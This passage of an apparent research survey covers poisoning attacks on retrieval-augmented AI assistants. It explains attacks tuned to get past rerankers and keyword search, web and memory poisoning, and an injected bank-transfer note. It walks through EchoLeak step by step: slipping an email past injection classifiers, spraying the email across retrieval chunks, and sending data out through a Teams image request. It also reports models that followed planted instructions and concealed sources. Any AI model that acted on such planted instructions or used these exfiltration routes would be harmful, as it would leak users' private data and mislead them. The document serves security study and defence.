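In a different test, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that an off-the-shelf reranker made almost no difference. In a system that reads three passages, AuthChain succeeded for 54% of questions without the reranker and 55% with it. The reranker had not been trained on the system's own documents, and it only reordered passages that the retriever had already chosen. A model that reads all three passages is not much affected by their order. The large reductions came from a reranker that could reject 95 of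 100 candidates. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that a larger pool of candidates reduced a newer attack's success, from 76% of questions when the reranker chose from 40 candidates to 63% when it chose from 100.

### Keyword search and the subject of the corpus

Keyword search often uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a mixture of BM25 and embeddings as a defence:

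score = α · v + (1 − α) · b

Here v is the embedding score and b is the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the weight on the embedding score. Suppose a planted text has v = 1.0 but shares few words with the question, so b = 0.1, while a genuine page has v = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The planted text ranks higher on embeddings alone. With α = 0.7, it scores 0.73 and the genuine page scores 0.74, so a keyword weight of 0.3 is enough to reverse the order in this example.

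Thornton's attack plants two documents, a mostly harmless one and one with dangerous advice, such as how to switch off a login check. An algorithm adjusts their wording to bring their embeddings closer to that of the target question. In a corpus of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum, both documents reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks (38%) when the system searched by embeddings alone. When the system also used keyword search, none of the 50 attacks got both documents into the top five at any of three values of α.

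Thornton then let the attacker optimise for both the keyword and embedding scores, and both documents were retrieved in all 25 attempts. He puts the attack's success rate at only 20% to 44%, because he also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless questions. By that standard, the original attack succeeded only 6% of the time against embeddings alone. The new attack did better by either measure, but it was tested on a sample of only 2,000 posts, so it had less competition. Keyword search stopped only attacks that weren't optimised for it. Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half the weight, but the new attack was most successful, at 44%, when keywords had the most weight.

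The attack's results also depended on the subject of the corpus. Thornton repeated the attack on Wikipedia articles, where security terms are rare. The system retrieved the planted documents every time, but it also retrieved them for nearly all the harmless test questions. Thornton counts all these attacks as failures because they are so conspicuous. But if an operator isn't watching for them, more users would receive the planted text.

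Detection was correspondingly easier on Wikipedia. On the F1 scale, where 1 means flagging every poisoned document and nothing else, a filter that looks for unusual vocabulary scored 0.40 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on the security forum. A method that compares how often a document is retrieved for sensitive and for harmless questions scored 0.63 and 0.17, respectively. The exact figures mean little because the comparison rests on nine attacks per corpus, but the explanation is plausible. In the insurer's mailbox, a fraudulent email about a claim would use the same words as other emails about claims.

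Thornton also tested attacks on a security vendor's collection of 156,777 documents. Three attacks written for other collections all failed, while three that he optimised with the vendor's embedding model ranked first or second. This suggests that attackers benefit from knowing the embedding model, but three cases of each are too few to conclude more.

### Questions in other words

An attacker who copies a question into the poisoned text depends on users asking something similar, and the evidence on how similar it must be is mixed. In RAG Security Bench, PoisonedRAG still succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions after the questions were reworded. In Hu and colleagues' tests on questions about the Harry Potter books, rewording cut the success of older attacks by 40% to 50%. They planted only one text per question, so a single failed match defeated the attack.

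Many assistants use the earlier turns of a conversation to rewrite the user's latest question before searching. In the benchmark, this rewriting also made poisoned texts harder to retrieve.

Systems that cover specialist subjects may be more vulnerable. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested medical question answering in 225 set-ups, combining five question sets, three collections, three retrievers and five kinds of planted information. The collections ranged from about 126,000 textbook passages to two million research abstracts. The attacker copied a question and appended the planted information, which was often unrelated to it, such as invented personal data. Success rates were high throughout. After GPT-4 reworded the questions, the planted text still reached the top two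 search results about 80% of the time in most set-ups.

Xian and colleagues explain this by the geometry of embeddings. Adding unrelated text to a question moves its embedding at a right angle to the original. Suppose the burst-pipe question again has the embedding (3, 4, 0), and the unrelated text moves the copy to (3, 4, 5). Their retrievers rank by the inner product, which is cosine similarity without the division by length. The planted text scores 3·3 + 4·4 + 0·5 = 25 and the genuine page on water damage, at (4, 3, 0), scores 24, so the planted text wins. Under cosine similarity, the page would win by 0.96 to 0.71. This fits the benchmark's finding that systems ranking by inner product are easier to poison than those using cosine similarity. The genuine medical passages were also often a poor match for the question, which made them easy to outrank.

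The medical study measured retrieval only, so its 80% is an upper limit on how often such an attack would change an answer.

### Poison designed for the whole pipeline

Three attacks from 2026 are designed to work despite splitting, reranking and rewording. Hu and colleagues' attack, Confundo, trains a small language model to write poisoned texts, rewarding those that a simulated RAG system retrieves and repeats. The simulation also rewords the question, cuts the text in two at a random point and scores whichever half works better. The model learns to state the false answer several times in short sentences, so that at least one half still contains a complete claim. A further reward for fluent wording makes the text harder to filter.

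The attacker needs no access to the target system. Confundo succeeded for 88% of the Harry Potter questions, using one planted text of about 31 words per question, passages of 128 tokens and Llama 3 8B. Without the training on splitting and rewording, success fell to 59%. Rewording the questions lowered the full version's success rate by about seven percentage points, and the off-the-shelf reranker lowered it to 78%. Keyword search offered little protection, as BM25 and a combined search engine almost always retrieved the planted texts.

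Nie and colleagues' attack, CRCP, optimises a document against several passage lengths at once and against a copy of a similar reranker. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, it succeeded for 92% of questions in the complete pipeline, about the same as with a bare retriever. Success fell to 56% without the part aimed at the reranker and to 61% without the part that allows for shifted passage boundaries, so reranking and shifted boundaries each weaken an attack that doesn't account for them. CRCP still succeeded at least 70% of the time with 128-character passages, even in systems that embed the whole document before splitting it.

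The attack in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* is simpler. A language model writes a focused, encyclopedic paragraph that opens with the false answer, because rerankers favour passages that answer the question directly. This succeeded against the trained reranker for 63% of questions in Natural Questions, without access to any part of the system. An attacker with a copy of the reranker can then change about five characters per text to raise the text's score, which increased the success rate to 72%. The altered texts also worked against a second reranker, though less well. Replacing the embedding retriever with BM25 did more to stop them, reducing the success rate from 72% to 49% on Natural Questions but only from 73% to 68% on HotpotQA.

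Defences that stop older attacks are less effective against these newer ones. In RAG Security Bench, a defence called TrustRAG, which filters passages and then resolves conflicts between them, kept the success rates of all 13 attacks on Natural Questions at 6% or less. Against TrustRAG, the reranker attack still succeeded 48% of the time, and CRCP 69% with GPT-4o. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another new attack. Without access to the retriever, that attack succeeded on 61% of Natural Questions, compared with 54% for PoisonedRAG. These figures are averages over three language models and nine set-ups, eight of them with a defence.

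### When attackers compete

If one repair firm can poison the insurer's answers, its rivals can too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark called PoisonArena to test this. In each round, between two and seven attackers target the same question, each with a different false answer. The researchers rotate the answers among the attackers so that nobody benefits from having the most believable one. They then give each attack a strength θ, with

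P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

GASLITE, the attack that optimises a passage against the retriever, has a θ of 1.69, and white-box PoisonedRAG has a θ of 0.11. The formula gives GASLITE an 83% chance of beating white-box PoisonedRAG.

When tested alone, GASLITE and PoisonedRAG had similar success rates of 87% and 84%. When they competed, GASLITE fell to 58% and PoisonedRAG to 12%, because GASLITE's passages pushed PoisonedRAG's out of the results. Some rankings reversed. For example, black-box PoisonedRAG did far better alone than the AdvDecoding attack (74% against 49%), but lost when the two competed.

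Competition between attackers hurts them more than it helps the user, who still gets a false answer when a rival attacker wins. When two to four attackers competed, GASLITE alone still succeeded for over 80% of questions. The low figure for PoisonedRAG therefore doesn't mean that the system has become more accurate.

### Do newer models resist?

Most of these studies used language models from 2025 or earlier, and many used small ones.

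| Study | Models that answered the questions |
|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 (three sizes), Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 |
| Nie and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Qwen2.5 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B |
| *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* | Llama 3 (3B and 8B), Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Gemma 9B, Vicuna 7B |
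| Hu and colleagues | Models including Qwen3 8B, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek 7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *ToxicRAG* | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B in the main tests |
| Thornton | GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 |
| Xian and colleagues | None (retrieval only) |

Newer models are not consistently harder to poison. When Zhang and colleagues planted a single PoisonedRAG text per question, the attack worked on 54% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset with GPT-3.5-turbo and 52% with the newer GPT-4o. Across the benchmark's ten models, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 54% to 76% of questions, and the prose version of CorruptRAG on 79% to 95%. Confundo's success rate varied only between 86% and 92%, and the models it misled included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

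Some models resist better, especially when the planted text is an instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the benchmark's black-box instruction on 65% of questions, while the other nine models followed it on 83% to 94%. Larger models may also resist better. Under the paragraph-writing attack in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, the 14B version of Qwen2.5 gave the false answer to 47% of questions and the 7B version to 68%.

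Users can't rely on the model's tone to detect poisoning. In He's test on building regulations, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

Of these studies, only Thornton's tested models released in 2026, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both makers have since released stronger ones. He gave each model 15 scenarios, with the two planted documents already in the context alongside five harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 8 with GPT-4o, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the true rate for GPT-5.3 could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%, so these results don't show whether it differs from GPT-4o or Claude.

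The scoring matters even more than the sample size. Thornton counted an attack as successful if the answer overlapped enough with the planted advice, so an answer that warned against the advice could also count. When a second language model judged the same answers for safety, it found violations in 7% of Claude's, 33% of GPT-5.3's and 87% of GPT-4o's. By this measure, the two 2026 models were much safer than GPT-4o.

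These results show that a 2026 model can still pass on harmful advice from a planted document. They don't show how often it would repeat a plausible false statement about an insurance policy, which contains nothing dangerous for safety training to catch. None of these studies ran a 2026 model behind a pipeline that splits documents, reranks passages and searches by keyword. The retrieval results are more likely to hold for newer models, because the retriever and reranker choose the passages before the language model receives them. How often a current model adopts a false passage in its context remains largely unmeasured.

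## What changes when the source is live and outsiders can edit it?

The experiments described so far planted texts in a fixed corpus. Its operator could in principle read every document, delete the bad ones and test the result. A live source has no finished collection to inspect. The insurer's assistant searches the web or the mailbox while the claims handler waits, and whatever it finds enters the context seconds later.

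### Why checking a live source is hard

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested search agents, which are language models connected to web search, in *SafeSearch*. They point out that developers can audit a curated corpus offline and patch it, whereas a search company's private algorithm determines what a search agent reads. If the insurer finds a false page in its own wiki, it can delete the page. On the web it can only block the address, and the attacker can publish the same text at another one. The best protection in the benchmark tests was having several correct documents compete with the planted one. The insurer can't ensure this on the web, because it can publish good pages about its own policies but can't control where they rank.

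Web pages also change after someone has checked them. Suppose the insurer reviews the websites of 200 repair firms in January and lets its assistant read them. If one firm adds a false claim in March, its site is still approved. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how quickly such a check goes out of date. The researchers found 9,676 web pages that contained instructions to AI systems in October 2025, then looked up older copies in the Internet Archive.

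| Age of the copy | Copies that already contained an instruction | Copies that a reviewer would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 6 months | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| 12 months | 65.8% | 34.2% |

A reviewer who checked these pages a year earlier would have found nothing wrong with about a third of them. The sample includes only pages that turned bad, so it can't show how many approved pages will turn bad. It suggests that a yearly review is too slow and that a quarterly one would catch most long-lived instructions.

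More frequent checks don't help if the website shows the checker a different page, a trick called cloaking. A web server can see a visitor's network address and the name its software gives, so it can send a clean page to a security scanner and a poisoned one to an AI assistant. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data would miss this. Checking the exact copy that the model will read addresses both cloaking and changes made between checks. The operator must then either run the check while the user waits or store the checked copy and let it become out of date.

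### Manipulating web search

There are three kinds of evidence on live sources. In laboratory demonstrations, researchers build the system or alter its search results, so they learn what a model does with a poisoned page that has already reached it. Demonstrations on live products also test whether the page gets through a company's real search engine and safeguards. Observed use by criminals or businesses shows that they think the method is worth trying, but often doesn't show whether it worked.

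In SafeSearch, a laboratory demonstration, Dong and colleagues wrote 300 harmless questions with the help of a language model, fetched real search results for each, and added one unreliable page to the end of each list. The page might contain misinformation, a hidden instruction, covert advertising, or biased or harmful material. They then counted how often the answer had the intended bad effect.

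The failure rate depended heavily on the model and on how it searched. GPT-4.1-mini failed 90.5% of the time when the software searched for the user's question and passed the results to the model. It failed 77.8% of the time when it could choose its own searches, and 57.4% in a "deep research" system that breaks up the question and searches repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, choosing its own searches, had the lowest rate of any combination, at 4.6%.

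These rates don't predict how often real users will get bad answers, because the bad page was present every time and the researchers kept only questions that a small model, Qwen3 8B, had already failed. But they didn't ask for persuasive pages, and an attacker would. The differences between the risks are probably more reliable than the totals. Misinformation was the most effective on average, and hidden instructions were less effective. GPT-5 never followed a hidden instruction when it chose its own searches, but it still failed some of the other tests. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages evidently does much less to stop it from relying on bad information in those pages.

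The same paper has some evidence on how often unreliable pages turn up without any attack. Of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical questions, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. In another test, an agent answered 1,000 health questions with and without search, and its yes-or-no answer changed on 46. Many of the changes were towards accepting risky or unproven treatments.

Dong and colleagues altered the results privately because manipulating real search rankings could harm other users. For similar reasons, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used a mock search service. Tests on live products therefore tend to use invented subjects that few people would search for.

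*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes an early test involving shopping. The researchers published pages for cameras that didn't exist and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the fake cameras 34.0% of the time. After the researchers hid an instruction in tiny white text on the page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. But they had told Bing to search their own website, so the pages didn't have to rank well in search results, which is difficult. Microsoft said at the time that it was building more protections, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

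Their analysis of competition has held up better over time. With four products on offer, each seller gained by adding a hidden instruction, whatever the other sellers did. But when all of them did so, all were recommended less often than if none had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through the search service Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several hidden instructions.

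Germain's informal test with the hot dog article also used live products. In his own account, reprinted in the Namibian Sun, he adds that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled and that other chatbots sometimes noted the article might be a joke. He then added a line saying it was not satire. According to dev.ua, the chatbots seemed to take the article more seriously after a while. An attacker with a live page can likewise watch how a product responds and edit the page until the attack works.

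*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic test on live products. A data void is a subject with little or no reliable content on the web, such as a new term, an outdated one, or a news event too recent to have been covered properly. The researchers invented 56 harmless claims, including one that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and skeptical tones.

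The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page included a warning. Skeptical questions helped slightly. The study was large enough to rule out that changing the tone or product would halve the attacker's odds, but too small to rule out a smaller benefit.

Getting into the search index mattered far more. The researchers put 20 pages on an established website and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. They put another 15 on new sites and left search engines to find them. The first 41 pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. Those pages alone account for a rate of 31% across all 56 (41/56 × 42.3%), so the other 15 can hardly ever have appeared. An attacker doesn't need an established website, but can't rely on simply putting a page online.

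A page's style also seems to affect whether it is retrieved. Guerra and colleagues examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved for a set of difficult research questions. The odds of retrieval were about 2.3 times as high for pages that used technical terms correctly and 2.1 times as high for pages with statistics near the top. Keyword stuffing, an old way to raise a page's search ranking, was associated with lower odds. These are correlations, but they are discouraging because an attacker can easily invent statistics.

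The 31% success rate comes from conditions that favored the attacker. Every question contained his unusual term or premise, as if the user had already heard the rumor, and an answer counted as a success even if it mentioned the page with a warning. One page, tied to a heavily covered news story, the Epstein files, succeeded only 11% of the time. One page is very little evidence, but the result fits the earlier finding that planted text does worse when it competes with plenty of genuine text.

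Data voids may also explain some real propaganda in chatbot answers. Several chatbots had used Kremlin-linked disinformation sites as sources, which Alyukov and colleagues (cited by Guerra and colleagues) attributed to data voids rather than to a flood of disinformation across the web. If they are right, publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects would help more than trying to reduce the total amount of propaganda.

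### Business feeds

A company's own records can be live sources too. Customers and suppliers write payment references, delivery notes, support messages and claim forms, and the company's database stores them alongside text its staff wrote. An assistant that reads the database may therefore read text from outsiders, even if it never accesses the web.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Blue41 demonstrated at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker only had to send a customer €0.02 and write instructions to the assistant in the transfer's description field. When the customer later asked to see recent transactions in the bank's app, the software fetched the records, including the description, and put them in the model's context. The model followed the instructions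 and showed the customer a fake request to log in again.

The message was believable because it appeared under the bank's name in the bank's own app, which customers have much less reason to distrust than an email claiming to be from the bank. The assistant could also add genuine account details to it. The attacker didn't need to guess the question precisely or outrank other documents, because a request for recent transactions automatically brings in a new transfer. The retrieval rate is therefore close to 100%, and success depends almost entirely on whether the model adopts the text.

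Bunq's existing guardrails, filters that look for malicious text, missed the attack because the instructions resembled ordinary transaction data and contained no familiar phrase such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Blue41 discussed several changes with the bank, including keeping unnecessary transaction fields out of the context, separating data from instructions, limiting outbound links and monitoring the assistant for unusual answers. The two companies then confirmed that the fix worked.

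This was a controlled demonstration on a live product, and Vissers and Van hamme report no criminal use of the flaw. They also give no success rate, and their company sells this kind of protection. But a single success is enough to establish that a stranger could write to the assistant's context for two cents. Keeping fields out is the most broadly useful of the remedies, because it also stops false statements. The insurer's assistant can total a customer's past payments from the dates and amounts, without reading what anyone typed in the reference field. It can't summarise a customer's complaint in the same way, since there the outsider's text is the thing the handler wants. (An assistant that can send email as well could leak data, where Bunq's could mislead.)

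### Agent memory

Some assistants save notes from earlier sessions in a memory and retrieve them when a later task seems related. The notes might record a user's preferences, a fact from a document or the steps that solved a previous problem. This memory is another corpus, but the assistant writes to it, often without anyone reviewing the notes.

Suppose a fraudster emails the insurer to say that a repair firm has changed its bank details. A handler asks the assistant to summarise the day's messages, and the assistant saves the new account number as a useful fact. The email is deleted as spam the next day. A month later, another handler asks how to pay the firm, and the retriever finds the saved note. The note may no longer mention the email, so it looks like something the company already knew. Removing the original document should end an ordinary corpus poisoning attack, but here the saved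 note remains.

Xu and colleagues list three attacks on agent memory: AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft. All three plant records that affect what an agent later retrieves, plans or does, and these records can persist across sessions. The evidence is limited and comes from laboratory research. Only these three of the survey's 42 attacks that begin by planting content target memory.

Persistence can make even an unreliable attack dangerous. If a poisoned note affects a session with probability p, the chance that it affects at least one of n sessions is

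1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of following a bad note in any one session, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%. This assumes that sessions are independent. In practice, a model that rejects a note once will probably reject it again for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. How long a bad note stays in memory still matters, and an expiry date would limit the number of sessions it reaches even if nobody noticed the attack. That number rises much faster if a whole department shares one memory.

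Combining web search with memory can increase the risks of both. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* warns that an agent that accepts a fake website as genuine may contaminate what it retrieves later. The error then becomes part of the agent's background knowledge and can affect more than one answer.

### How common are planted instructions, and do they work?

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions, and checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions. Outsiders wrote the other fifth, with 17.6% in material supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% in comments and other user posts.

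Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by apparent aim, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it print random numbers | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
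| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of this is closer to protest or self-defence than to crime. Promotion, where a business tries to improve what an AI says about it, matters most to the insurer. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by a security company's research team, gives the example of a spa in Costa Rica whose web page contained hidden text asking for an entirely positive review.

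The count is a minimum because a phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages and cloaked pages. It also can't find false statements that contain no instruction, which were the more effective kind in SafeSearch.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text (8.0% for the smallest models). The rate was 1.1% when they were given the page's HTML code, partly because the code shows that the instruction is hidden and partly because long pages exceeded some models' limits. Commercial closed models followed the instructions in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

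The result for plain text matters for RAG systems because ingestion software commonly strips a page down to its text. This makes the page easier to index, but it also removes the signs that some of the text was hidden from human visitors.

Criminal use exists but looks fairly crude. Google scanned several monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each and found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute number and described most of the instructions as experiments or pranks. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that criminals now sell tools for these attacks by subscription on closed forums.

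Zscaler examined a more elaborate scheme. The scheme's operators set up a web page that looked like documentation for a Python package, with hidden text telling AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a payment tool, using a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four models paid, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The operators' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than $3, so those payments may have come from earlier frauds. One website linked to the scheme is also on Unit 42's list, so the two reports cover some of the same activity.

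Dong and colleagues describe the clearest loss, in which a developer used code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. ChatGPT had worked as intended by finding code and passing it on. The attack used no hidden command, so a defence that looks only for instructions would have had nothing to detect.

### The cost of cutting off live sources

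An operator could avoid most of these attacks by letting the assistant read only reviewed documents, but some of its answers would then be out of date. When its index came from the wrong year, the system Lewis and colleagues built misidentified most world leaders. Most subjects change less than who holds office, but an insurer's staff also ask about things that change, such as whether a repair firm is still trading.

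Suppose that 5% of questions depend on something that has changed since the last review, and that attackers have poisoned the live answers to 0.1% of questions. Cutting off the live source is then worthwhile only if a poisoned answer does more than 50 times as much harm as a stale one (5% / 0.1%). A poisoned answer about a firm's opening hours almost certainly doesn't do that much more harm, but one about its bank details easily could, because a stale account number causes a failed payment while a poisoned one sends the money to a thief. Operators therefore have to decide separately for each kind of question whether to use the live source.

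Dong and colleagues found that agents were also more vulnerable to attack when they received fewer search results. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate was 49.9% when the researchers made it run exactly three searches and 36.7% when they made it run nine, because the later searches gave it a chance to find conflicting evidence.

A single reliable page may protect an agent even more. Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 judged the fake site legitimate when it received it among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it received it alone. When the agent also received the official site, none of the 26 models judged the fake one legitimate.

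## How does a retrieved document lead to data theft?

Most of the planted documents described so far change what an assistant tells its user. A planted document can also make the assistant send private data to an outsider who has no account and never talks to the assistant. This works only if the model follows an instruction in the document and there is an exfiltration channel, a route for the data to leave the system and reach the attacker. Researchers demonstrated this on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and again in 2026, using emails that nobody had to open.

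### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Suppose the claims handler asks the insurer's assistant to summarise an email from a repair firm. A person would give the operator's instructions, the handler's request and the email very different authority. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the model receives all three as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text it processes, and can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the email might contain a request for a customer's claim file, which the model may treat as part of its task.

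Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate inputs for instructions and data. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) suggest putting markers around outside text and instructing the model never to obey the text inside them. That should help, but the model still has to interpret the markers and the instruction as text, so a firm separation has to come from the software around the model.

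A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. The insurer's wiki page on burst pipes is largely a set of instructions, and the assistant should apply them. A handler may also ask what a customer wants the company to do, and the assistant can't answer if it ignores the customer's requests.

The theft depends on the assistant's permissions. The repair firm can't open the insurer's claim files, but the assistant can, because it works on behalf of a handler who may read them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. An ordinary access check wouldn't stop this, since the assistant reads only files that the handler may read.

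### Three conditions for theft

Willison argues that theft becomes easy when an assistant can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The insurer's assistant has all three features. The table compares it with versions that lack at least one.

| Version of the assistant | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki, claim files, mailbox, web search, sending email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
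| Public policy documents and web search | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wiki, claim files, sending email | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| Wiki, claim files, mailbox, answers shown as plain text | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

The version with only public documents can still give wrong answers, but it has no private data to steal. The other two reduced versions are less certain to prevent theft. Without the mailbox, untrusted text can still get in through claim files, which contain descriptions that customers wrote. In the plain-text version, a handler might paste an answer into a reply to the attacker.

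Email is the obvious way to send stolen data out, but any request for a web address can also do it. An address can carry data after the name of the site, just as the address of a search results page often contains the search terms. Whoever runs the site can record every address requested from it. If the assistant requests an address on the attacker's site that includes a policy number, the attacker gets the number, even if no page exists at that address. Web search can therefore meet two of Willison's conditions if the assistant is allowed to open any address.

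The earlier formula for a single planted text needs one more factor for theft:

theft rate = retrieval rate × adoption rate × exit rate

Suppose the retriever picks the attacker's email for 40% of questions, the model follows the planted instruction in 5% of those cases (the adoption rate), and the data gets out in 90% of the cases where it does (the exit rate). The theft rate is 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.018, or 18 thefts per 1,000 questions. Halving the adoption rate reduces this to nine. Closing every exit reduces it to zero however the model behaves, but the operator must know about all of them.

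Willison's conditions cover only theft by the assistant. The attacker at Bunq didn't need the assistant to send data out, because the fake login request was meant to make the customer hand over the details himself.

### EchoLeak: one email, no clicks

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't query it, but they can email the people who do. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found a way to steal data through Copilot with a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

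The email first had to get past an injection classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them away from Copilot. Microsoft calls these XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifiers. According to Ravia, who worked on the attack, the team got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Office email often contains requests to find, summarise and forward things, so the classifier had little to distinguish the attack from ordinary messages. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce.

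The retriever then had to pick the email when an employee asked Copilot about something else. An email stored as one passage matches only a narrow range of questions, so the researchers wrote a long email that the system would split into many passages. They repeated the same instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave, so that each passage could match different questions. This attack relied on document splitting, which weakened several of the poisoning attacks described earlier.

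Ravia calls the technique "RAG spraying". The team had also considered a subtler version that adds random characters to copies of the same text. In tests with an OpenAI embedding model, this lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, while the team expected a language model to understand both equally well. An attacker could use such copies to cover many subjects, but would need to know which embedding model Copilot used, and the team didn't. The plain headings were enough to get the email retrieved for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't report how often this worked.

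The email, once in the context, gave the model instructions to put the most sensitive information from that context into a web address on the attacker's server. The information that could leak therefore depended partly on what the employee had asked. According to Ravia, it could include the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's files and messages, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

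Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the researchers needed another way to get data out. They first tried a link in Copilot's answer, but Copilot removed external links before showing an answer. Its filter recognised only the usual link notation and missed a standard alternative that puts the address on a separate line. Links written the other way stayed in the answer, but the employee still had to click them.

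Using an image removed the need for a click, because browsers load images automatically. The same alternative notation got the image past the filter. But the browser blocked it, because the content security policy on Copilot's web page listed the domains from which images could be loaded, and the attacker's server wasn't one of them.

So the researchers looked for a permitted domain that would pass the request on. A SharePoint service did this only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Microsoft Teams service required no such step. The browser requested an image from Teams, which was allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee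 would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and the details became public on June 11. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Ravia says the team knew of no setting that a customer's administrators could have used to prevent the attack.

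Willison lists 14 demonstrations of similar data theft on real products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack, so Reddy and Gujral understate earlier prompt injections when they describe them as largely theoretical. In a note on EchoLeak, Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of those attacks. Unlike in the earlier attacks, the employee didn't have to click anything or direct Copilot to the malicious document. Willison also says that makers promptly fixed almost all the earlier flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data left. This didn't remove the model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

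### ReLeak: three more exits

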